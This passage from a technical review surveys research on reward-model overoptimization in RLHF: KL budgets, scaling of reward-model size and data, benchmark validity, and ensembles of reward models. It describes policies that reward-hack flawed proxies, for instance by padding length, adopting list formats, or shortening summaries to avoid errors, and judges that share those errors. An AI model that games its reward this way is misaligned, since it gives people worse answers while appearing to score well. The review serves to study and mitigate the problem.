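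HedgeTune converts each proxy score to a rank u between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of n samples has a rank with density n·u^(n−1), so the average true reward for any n depends only on how true reward varies with rank. HedgeTune finds the n at which the slope of this average is zero.

Suppose, for example, that the average true reward at rank u is u − u^100. Quality then rises steadily with proxy rank through most of the range, but collapses at the very top, from 0.94 at the 95th percentile to 0.62 at the 99th and 0 at the maximum. The average true reward of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100):

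| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

The threshold is n = 10, a KL divergence of only 1.4 nats, and by n = 100 the whole gain is gone.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the threshold easy to find. As stated, the theorem is too general, because it covers any bounded true reward. If we add u^10,000 to the example, so that the best-scoring responses are good, the average true reward rises to 0.82 at n = 10, falls to 0.18 at n = 1,000 and rises again to 0.91 at n = 100,000. The result does hold for best-of-n when quality changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises. That may be common, but a developer can't assume it.

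The team also used HedgeTune to adjust soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, favoring those with higher proxy scores. A sharpness setting determines how strongly it favors them, from a uniformly random pick to ordinary best-of-n. In an artificial test, the proxy was correct except among the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower true scores. From an n of about 50 upward, the best sharpness setting gave an expected true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n did. In a more realistic test with small learned reward models, HedgeTune found the peak whenever true reward rose and then fell. Some proxies were misleading from the start, and for those the best choice was the unchanged initial policy.

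HedgeTune doesn't depend on the 2022 formulas, which helps if those formulas don't fit a developer's data. But it needs true scores for a calibration sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores from a language model judge or a larger, more expensive reward model. With the same scores, a developer could use the estimator from *WebGPT* to plot the whole best-of-n curve and pick the highest point. HedgeTune therefore saves some computation, but it doesn't reduce the number of true scores a developer needs.

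### Staying where the reward model has data

All these limits keep the policy near its starting point or below some score, but a reward model's reliability depends on which responses it was trained on. Dai and colleagues tried to identify directly which responses the training data support. They trained each reward model both to score its training responses and to predict each next token in them. A token is unsupported if the model gives it zero probability at that point in the text, and a response is unsupported if it contains any such token.

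Lack of support proved a useful warning sign. The team paired responses generated during training with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the response generated during training was supported, but on only 58.1% when it was unsupported; guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued.

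Behavior-supported policy optimization gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled 30,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters. With all three proxies, gold reward kept rising along with proxy reward. Under an ordinary KL penalty, gold reward began to fall at shorter distances than the new method could safely reach, at every coefficient tested.

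The safe distance in nats therefore depends on the direction the policy moves. A KL budget has to be small enough for the worst direction training might take, which rules out good policies that are far from the initial one but still within the reward model's data. The new method can't correct a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences from its data, and its mathematical guarantee of steady improvement applies only to the proxy reward. Dai and colleagues also warn that for prompts unlike any in the reward model's data, there may be no supported response.

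### Should the budget grow with the data?

More comparisons should make a reward model safer to optimize against, so a developer with more data should be able to use a larger KL budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a rule for how much larger. In its theoretical model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. A policy at a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), the ceiling described earlier. The paper adds a second ceiling that depends on the number of comparisons, M.

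The argument for it is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The rewards are independent, so the data reveal nothing about any other response, and a policy can't do better than always choosing the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. If only a fraction p of the responses are suitable for a given prompt, about 2pM remain to choose from. Combining the two ceilings gives

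gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data limit the gain, and moving further from the initial policy can't raise the ceiling. The paper therefore recommends a budget that grows in proportion to ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If the budget grows by one nat for each nat of ln M, doubling the data raises it by about 0.7 nats, and 500 times as much data raises it by ln 500, or about 6.2 nats.

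For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, so adding 6.2 nats means multiplying n by about 500. The number of samples per answer could therefore grow as fast as the number of comparisons.

The theory only loosely determines this figure. To show that the ceiling is roughly attainable, the paper constructs a dataset that compares every pair among √(2M) responses, which is enough to rank them all. The gain from choosing by that ranking levels off near K = ln(p√(2M)), which grows only half as fast as ln M. With M = 300,000 and p = 1, the ceiling levels off at 13.3 nats and the gain from the constructed dataset at 6.7. The same 500-fold increase in data would then justify between 3.1 and 6.2 extra nats. The value of p is unknown in practice, and setting it to 0.01 instead of 1 would lower both levelling-off points by about 4.6 nats. The rule therefore describes how a budget should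 change with more data, but a developer still needs another way to set the initial budget.

The assumption of independent rewards is also strong. A real reward model is useful because it generalizes from the responses in its data to similar ones that nobody compared, which is impossible in the theoretical model.

The paper tests the prediction with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Splitting these into pairs gave 300 comparisons per prompt. The team saved each proxy at various points as M grew from 600 to 300,000. They then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward for each M.

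For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten values of M (an R² of 0.992). The alternatives had the same number of fitted coefficients:

| Peak gold reward grows with | R², 0.6-billion-parameter proxy |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Both √(ln M) and ln M clearly fit the data better than √M or M. For this proxy, the difference between √(ln M) and ln M is not statistically significant, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. They are hard to distinguish because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. If we make them agree at M = 600 and M = 300,000, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between those points. For the two larger proxies without label noise, √(ln M) did fit significantly better.

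These fits describe the height of the peak, but a KL budget depends on the KL at which the peak occurs. The budget rule holds if the theory is right, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. Best-of-8,192 also reaches only 8 nats, so if gold reward was still rising there for the largest datasets, the true peak would have been higher and at a larger KL than the recorded one.

The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement probably came from the wider variety of prompts, so collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

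Finally, the team trained no policy and used no human judges. Instead of running reinforcement learning, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty, which gave similar fits. But the 2022 experiments found different curves for best-of-n and PPO, so a rule tested only on samples from the initial policy may not hold for a policy that training has moved far from it.

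### What developers do now

No published training run seems to have set its KL budget from fitted values of α and β. Current teaching uses the 2022 curves mainly as a warning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a KL penalty in its diagram of RLHF and sketches the rise and fall of true reward, but the sketch is schematic. The book advises evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

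Practice is more divided when an automatic check supplies the reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the dominant algorithms as PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each response against others to the same prompt. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large projects from 2025 that successfully trained reasoning models without a KL penalty. One used plain PPO with rule-based rewards. The other removed the penalty from a GRPO-style method, on the grounds that the model may move far from its starting point if this supports better reasoning.

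A KL budget measured in 2022 would be hard to apply to models that produce long reasoning, because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. An average divergence of 0.02 nats per token comes to 4 nats for a 200-token answer and 200 nats for 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

Some teams keep a penalty for these tasks for other reasons, such as to keep the model exploring. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the entropy (randomness) of the model's outputs fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. With a penalty coefficient that started at 0.005 and dropped to zero by step 80, the model explored for longer and continued to improve.

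In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL penalty made GRPO's error grow during training on tasks with sparse rewards. That penalty measured distance from the recent policy that had generated the training data, so it kept updates stable but didn't limit how far the policy could eventually move from its starting point. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compared training with and without a KL penalty and found no noticeable difference.

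For learned reward models, the *Wasserstein* paper calls KL control a "last-resort hedge". A smaller budget limits the damage a flawed proxy can do, but the policy still optimizes that proxy, and the paper argues that improving the reward is a more direct remedy.

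## How large a reward model, and how much preference data, do the curves call for?

Developers can improve a reward model by making it larger or training it on more comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested both, along with the effect of a larger policy.

### Larger reward models

In the size experiment, the team varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. As Lambert notes, gold reward peaked later and then fell more gently with larger reward models. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase lowered β by about the same amount. α also changed with size for best-of-n, but it barely changed for reinforcement learning, so there the team used one value of α for every reward model and let only β vary.

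At 1 nat, a reward model with 3 million parameters gave about the same gold reward (α) as one a thousand times larger, and size mattered only with further optimization.

To see what a lower β is worth, suppose that α is 0.5 and that each tenfold increase in size lowers β by 0.03. These numbers are made up, but the formulas then give:

| Reward-model parameters | β | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at 20 nats |
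|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.26 | 6.3 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 30 million | 0.23 | 10.5 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 300 million | 0.20 | 20.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 billion | 0.17 | 48.5 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

At a fixed KL divergence of 20 nats, each tenfold increase in reward model size adds 0.20 to the gold reward. The peak gold reward rises by 0.09, then 0.15, then 0.29, because a better reward model also lets the policy move further before quality falls. A developer who switches to a larger reward model but keeps the old KL budget gets only part of the benefit.

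The trend can't continue forever. Three more tenfold steps in this example would put the peak at about 36,000 nats, and β would eventually become negative. The 2022 experiment also makes large reward models look better than they are, because the largest proxy was half the size of the 6-billion-parameter gold model it imitated. With enough data, a proxy built like the gold model could in principle copy it almost perfectly, but no reward model can copy people that way.

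For best-of-n, halving β while α stays the same doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak would move from 6.25 nats to 25, and its height would rise from 1.25 to 2.5. But best-of-n can't reach 25 nats in practice. At n = 1,000, halving β would raise the gold reward from 1.25 to 1.84, which is less than half the increase in peak height.

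*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) found a similar size effect on math problems, where correct answers replace the gold model. It used reward models that score each step of a solution. Going from best-of-4 to best-of-64 improved results by 4 to 6% with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, but by only 2 to 3% with a 1-billion-parameter one. The 1-billion-parameter model also showed severe reward hacking on the harder of two test sets, where a 3-billion-parameter model was competitive with the largest one. The two smaller models started from instruction-tuned checkpoints to help them perform better, so size wasn't the only difference.

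### More comparisons

To test the effect of data, Gao and colleagues fixed the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, they tried every combination of reward model size and number of comparisons. More comparisons raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly than they had with model size, and they gave no formula for the change.

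With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Above that threshold, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, the larger ones didn't need much less data to reach it. The team warned that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be an artifact of the setup.

A reward model trained on few comparisons also gets few updates to its parameters, and either shortage could explain the threshold. To separate them, the team trained some reward models on the same 2,000 comparisons four times:

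| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Four passes over 2,000 comparisons involve as many updates as one pass over 8,000. But the extra passes brought only 7% of the improvement in loss that the larger dataset brought, and no improvement in gold reward, so the reward models needed new comparisons.

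The team chose these amounts to fall on either side of the threshold, so the test is weak evidence about repeating a large dataset. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT reward model for a single pass because, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, further passes quickly led to overfitting. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) got better results in *RewardBench 2*. They trained many reward models with different settings, and eight of the eighteen best were trained for two passes over their data. Some of these also did well when the researchers optimized policies against them. A second pass is cheap compared with new labels, so it is probably worth trying.

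In 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplied the missing formula for data by fitting a √(ln M) curve to peak gold reward, where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 90% as much gold reward as going from 3,000 to 30,000. Each tenfold increase in data therefore brings a roughly equal gain, much as it does with reward model size.

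However, that experiment didn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more updates. Each proxy made a single pass through the comparisons, with 600 in every update, and the results for smaller datasets came from earlier points in the same pass. A proxy trained on 600 comparisons had therefore received one update, and a proxy trained on 300,000 had received 500. Some of the fitted improvement may come from the extra updates.

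The 2026 curve also makes a threshold at 2,000 comparisons unlikely. For the smallest proxy, the team fitted ten points evenly spaced in √(ln M), about three of them at or below 2,000 comparisons. If those three had all been at the same low level and the rest had risen in a straight line, R² would have been about 0.96, but it was 0.992. Perhaps the newer Qwen3 models needed fewer comparisons because they had already learned more about what makes a good answer. In any case, the threshold matters little in practice for general-purpose assistants, since Stiennon and colleagues had released over 30 times as many comparisons by 2020.

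### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy overoptimized a reward model about as much as a smaller one, though one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's errors sooner. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter reward model and then against one with 3 billion. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

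After the same number of training steps, the larger policy was closer to its starting point than the smaller one. The team suggested an explanation from earlier work that treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior. On this view, a larger policy starts with a better model of how people write demonstrations but doesn't optimize harder against the reward model.

Two sizes only a factor of five apart can't establish a trend. Pan and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes and found abrupt drops in true reward. In direct alignment, larger models overoptimized less.

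### Validation loss as a shortcut

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. If so, a developer choosing between a larger reward model and more labels could lower the loss in whichever way is cheapest.

They plotted validation loss against gold reward at n = 1,000 for the different combinations, and described the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis. It is weak partly because best-of-1,000 is a mild test, only 5.9 nats from the initial policy. Two reward models can lead to similar gold reward at that distance and very different gold reward further out. The plot also covers only best-of-n.

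There is a simple theory in which such a number would be enough. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, started from the normal-distribution model of regressional Goodhart. The accuracy of the proxy, meaning how often it prefers the same response as the gold model, then determines what share of a gain in proxy reward is real. They calculated the relationship numerically, but a standard result about correlated normal variables gives it exactly:

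real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

| Accuracy | Real share of the proxy gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

Gold reward never falls in this model, though, so the theory leaves out the very thing that a developer most needs to predict.

Wen and colleagues trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same data, after randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. Among pairs with similar accuracy, gold reward under best-of-n barely fell for some and clearly fell for others, so even reward models of the same size can be equally accurate without being equally robust.

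### Do benchmarks predict the result of optimization?

The direct way to judge a reward model is to optimize a policy against it and ask people whether the answers improved. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the full pipeline as prohibitively expensive to run. They ran it for nine reward models to build a cheaper test. This took 12,190 human votes, about 1,350 per reward model, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. Most developers instead rely on benchmarks that measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses.

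A reward model's accuracy predicts its best-of-n performance fairly well. The benchmark from Malik and colleagues has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. They scored 113 reward models on it, then used each one to pick the best of 16 answers to questions in math, coding and other subjects. The correlation between the benchmark scores and the scores of the chosen answers was 0.87. But best-of-16 is only 1.8 nats from the initial policy, so this test stops well before most of the peaks in the examples above.

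Larger reward models do modestly better on this benchmark. The best ones the team trained from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 scored 72.8 and 76.1. The top score in their table, 84.1, belongs to another group's 8-billion-parameter model, which beat several models with 70 billion or more. At least by this measure, a good training recipe can improve a reward model more than a ninefold increase in size does.

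A reward model's accuracy is a poorer guide to the results of reinforcement learning than to those of best-of-n sampling. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, accuracy's rank correlation with the optimized policy's results was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. They also found that the most informative test pairs were middling and poor responses for best-of-n, but very good and middling ones for PPO. This makes sense if PPO pushes the policy further, since the reward model then has to tell good answers from slightly better ones.

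Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models on an 8-billion-parameter policy. Very low benchmark scores went with poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. However, the paper reports the best checkpoint from each run, so a reward model that collapsed soon after its peak would look as good as one that held up.

The reward model's origin mattered more. Results dropped sharply when it came from a different starting model than the policy or had trained on a different kind of prompt, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models. The team advises applying a top-ranked reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading that reward model.

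### Accurate but slow

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between their scores. Suppose a reward model scores the three responses a policy is likely to write at 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, and gives high scores only to responses the policy almost never writes. Even if it ranks every response correctly, it gives the policy almost nothing to learn from.

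They call the spread of scores among the policy's own responses the reward variance, and prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another, so the best reward model depends on the policy. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for that method.

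In their main experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward, and the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six other reward models as proxies. One proxy ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together, and it raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, another proxy raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of responses. The negative correlation is weaker evidence against accuracy than it looks, because it comes from only six reward models, one of which the team had built to be accurate but to raise true reward slowly.

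These results fit the 2022 curves better than they seem to, because Razin and colleagues measured progress per pass through the data, while the curves measure it per unit of distance from the initial policy. The more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence, and policies trained on proxies leveled off sooner and sometimes got worse. Reward variance mostly determines how fast a policy moves along its curve, while accuracy has more effect on how high the curve goes. A developer with a small training budget may care more about reward variance.

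### Scoring reward models by their curves

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, put the 2022 best-of-n formula to direct use. They fitted it to the gold reward and to the proxy reward, and defined the degree of overoptimization as

area between the two curves / area under the gold curve

The measurements covered 14 open reward models on math problems, with n up to 1,024. They predicted how well policies did after both best-of-n and PPO, and explained more than 70% of the variation in the PPO results.

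The name "degree of overoptimization" is a little misleading, because the measure also counts harmless cases in which gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. If gold reward always rises by two-thirds as much as proxy reward, for example, the degree is 0.5. The measure also requires fitting the formula to proxy reward, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to do satisfactorily.

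It also takes over 500,000 model calls per reward model, so the team looked for tests that predict it with fewer calls. The math portion of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, explained at most about 3% of the variation. It compares correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by GPT-4, and the human solutions are much shorter, so a reward model can score well by preferring shorter solutions. A test with three correct and three wrong solutions from a variety of models explained between 84% and 94%. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also found that RewardBench scores were only weakly related to the results of optimization, and it recommends comparing each correct solution with several wrong ones.

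Kim and colleagues found an example of Goodhart's law in their own results. The tests that best predicted the degree of overoptimization weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One of them explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another test explained over 83%. With at most 14 reward models, this difference could easily be chance. Still, their advice to use the degree of overoptimization as a check when designing benchmarks, and not as the goal, seems sensible.

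### How developers choose a size

Developers' stated reasons for their choices have little to do with α and β. OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT policies of every size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable and they greatly increased the compute PPO needed. Part of that increase came from the value function, a second model that PPO uses to predict rewards, which OpenAI initialized as a copy of the reward model. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

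OpenAI made this choice before the curves existed. It need not conflict with them, because they predict that reward model size matters little when optimization is light. In the example with four sizes, the largest reward model beats the smallest by 0.60 at 20 nats but by only 0.12 at 4 nats.

Later developers often preferred larger reward models. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a reward model at least as large as the policy is often more effective, because larger models judge answers better. It also reports that Meta started Llama 2's reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that the two would share knowledge. Starting from a checkpoint limits the reward model to the sizes of the available chat models. The experiments by Malik and colleagues support using a reward model related to the chat model, regardless of the size the curves imply.

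Developers can choose a large reward model without relying on the 2022 results. Anthropic was already training policies against 52-billion-parameter reward models in April 2022, six months before Gao and colleagues published. Larger language models are better at most things, which is reason enough to make that choice. The documented uses of the formulas are in research, such as the measure that Kim and colleagues built. It is hard to find a production model whose developers used a fitted curve to choose the size of its reward model.

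Such a developer would have to train several small reward models on the same comparisons, optimize a policy against each, and measure true quality at several distances to estimate β. They could then extend the trend to larger sizes and compare the predicted gain with the extra cost. But the measurements would need a trusted judge, a requirement that also makes KL budgets hard to set, and the trend might not hold at the larger size. If a larger reward model is too expensive, the developer could instead train several small ones and combine their scores.

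## Do ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimization?

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response, and a rule for combining their scores into one reward. If a response exploits an error in one model, the others may still give it an ordinary score. In most experiments, ensembles reduce overoptimization. They fail when the models share an error, and reward models trained on the same comparisons share many errors.

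### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the scores. A cautious developer can take the minimum instead, so that a response earns a high reward only if every model scores it highly. Another cautious rule starts from the mean and subtracts a multiple, w, of the variance, which penalizes disagreement:

combined score = mean − w × variance

Suppose three reward models score three responses, and w is 0.5:

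| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.2, 3.8 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| B | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| C | 0, 0, 6 | 2.00 | 0 | −2.00 |

The mean ranks A above B because of a single very high score, while both cautious rules rank B above A. The variance rule also gives C a lower score than any of the three models did. If the third model had given C a 3 instead of a 6, the combined score would have risen to 0, so a higher score from one model can lower the combined score.

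Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −c × ln(average of e^(−r/c))

Here r is a model's score and c sets the degree of caution. A very large c gives the mean score, and a c close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the variance rule with w = 1/(2c). For response C, whose scores are far from normal, the full formula with c = 1 gives 0.40 instead of −2.

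Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, although they calculate that five models estimate the variance with a typical error of 71%. They suggest using the KL penalty's coefficient as c, so developers have one less setting to tune. With a coefficient of 0.01, w would be 50, whereas the experiments described below used values of 0.1 and 0.5 for w, so this default needs testing before use.

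Taking the minimum has another weakness, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary and can differ from one prompt to the next. If one model scored every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others did, it would always supply the minimum, and the other models would have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

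### Five proxies and a gold model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, and the team trained five proxies on those comparisons. The proxies, which had 44 million parameters in the main experiments, all started from the same pretrained model. They differed only in their random seed, which set the output layer's initial values and the order of the training data. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, the team also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed.

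"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" reports best-of-n results up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Without label noise, none of the three ensemble rules (mean, minimum and variance) led to overoptimization, and final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies. With noise, the improvement reached about 75% (the abstract gives 70%). The minimum and the variance rule still prevented overoptimization, but the mean did not.

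These percentages compare gold rewards at the largest n, where a single proxy may be well past its peak. A developer who would have stopped at the peak gains less from switching to an ensemble.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it lost a good deal of gold reward. We would expect roughly this result if a penalty alone acts like early stopping, as the 2022 results suggested.

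The team also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed during PPO. When the policy optimized their mean, the variance of their scores almost tripled without label noise and grew about 2.5-fold with it. Under the variance rule with w = 0.1, the variance in the noisy case grew by only about 20%. Optimizing the mean moved the policy toward responses that the proxies disagreed about, which would be expected if the policy were exploiting the errors of individual proxies.

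Adding a fourth proxy improved results noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. Ensembles also helped at every tested amount of training data and every tested proxy size up to 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer can combine them with larger reward models and more comparisons. Coste and colleagues argue that an ensemble takes fewer resources than a larger reward model, because it needs only more fine-tuning, while a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model to start from.

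### Human labels and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google wanted ensembles whose members differed more. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each size. They fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, and both used comparisons made by people.

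The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. The training comparisons determine how a reward model scores familiar responses, but its scores for unfamiliar ones depend partly on chance. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

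The team built ensembles of five and used a larger reward model as the judge. For summaries under best-of-n, with the largest reward models and the mean rule, the chosen summaries beat the initial policy's this often:

| Reward models | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

Using reward models with different pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. The rule for combining their scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

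In reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the optimized reward rose. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles that shared their pretraining, and least with the more diverse ensembles, where it happened only with the smallest reward models. But the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could share their errors. The team found more reward hacking when it used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, as the judge.

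In the assistant data, about 8% of answers had a particular list format, and the preferred answers were no more likely to have it than the rejected ones. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers had this format. The policy's summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The passages copied from the original post also became about twice as long.

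Another task rewarded summaries for being consistent with their source. The policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded this shortcut, and ensembling helped little.

The evaluation was automatic, so it doesn't show how much people would have disliked the lists or the long summaries. But the training data gave little reason to prefer lists and no reason to double the length of a summary.

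### Why the results differ

Both teams found that ensembles beat single reward models, but they disagree on whether an ensemble can remove overoptimization completely. Coste and colleagues reported that an ensemble with a small KL penalty did.

The diversity of the ensembles can't explain why Coste's results were more favorable than those of Eisenstein and colleagues. All of Coste's proxies shared their pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker design.

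The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. In Coste's experiment, as in the 2022 one, the gold model both labeled the data and judged the results, so its errors went undetected. The artificial label noise was also an easy case, because randomly reversed labels don't favor any feature of an answer. Human labelers can have consistent biases, and every reward model trained on their comparisons can learn those biases.

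The two teams also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for a fixed 3,000 steps in most experiments and recorded gold reward along the way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty. They point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so it may also have exploited the reward model less fully. This concern applies only to reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, Coste's team optimized much further, to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, compared with about 3.2 for Eisenstein's team.

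Finally, a judge that shares the reward models' errors will miss some of the overoptimization, as the comparison with PaLM 2 showed. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### When every model is wrong in the same way

An ensemble can give a high score to an absurdly long answer if all its members favor length. Suppose longer answers are slightly better in the training data, and three reward models learn to add 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 words. For an answer with 1,000 extra words, they add 8, 10 and 12 points. The minimum is 8 and keeps rising with length, so the minimum rule rewards padding without limit. With w = 0.5, the variance rule starts to penalize extra length only beyond 3,750 extra words.

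All the models in this example score longer answers higher, though by different amounts. Their training data contained no extremely long answers, so training did not correct this. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research which found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between categories but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves a policy away from that data, toward responses where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

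Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the models' scores can reveal an error that all the models share. If every model scores a response one point too high, the scores are the same as if the response were one point better and every model were right, so no statistic calculated from them, including their variance, can distinguish the two cases. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a human judgment or a test of whether the answer is correct.

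Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on grade-school math problems, using the average judgment of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the average judgment kept rising. This is a hard test for an ensemble because one of the four judges was the model being trained, and a single judge can raise the average. The experiment doesn't show whether using the lowest of the four judgments would have worked better.

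### How much does another model add?

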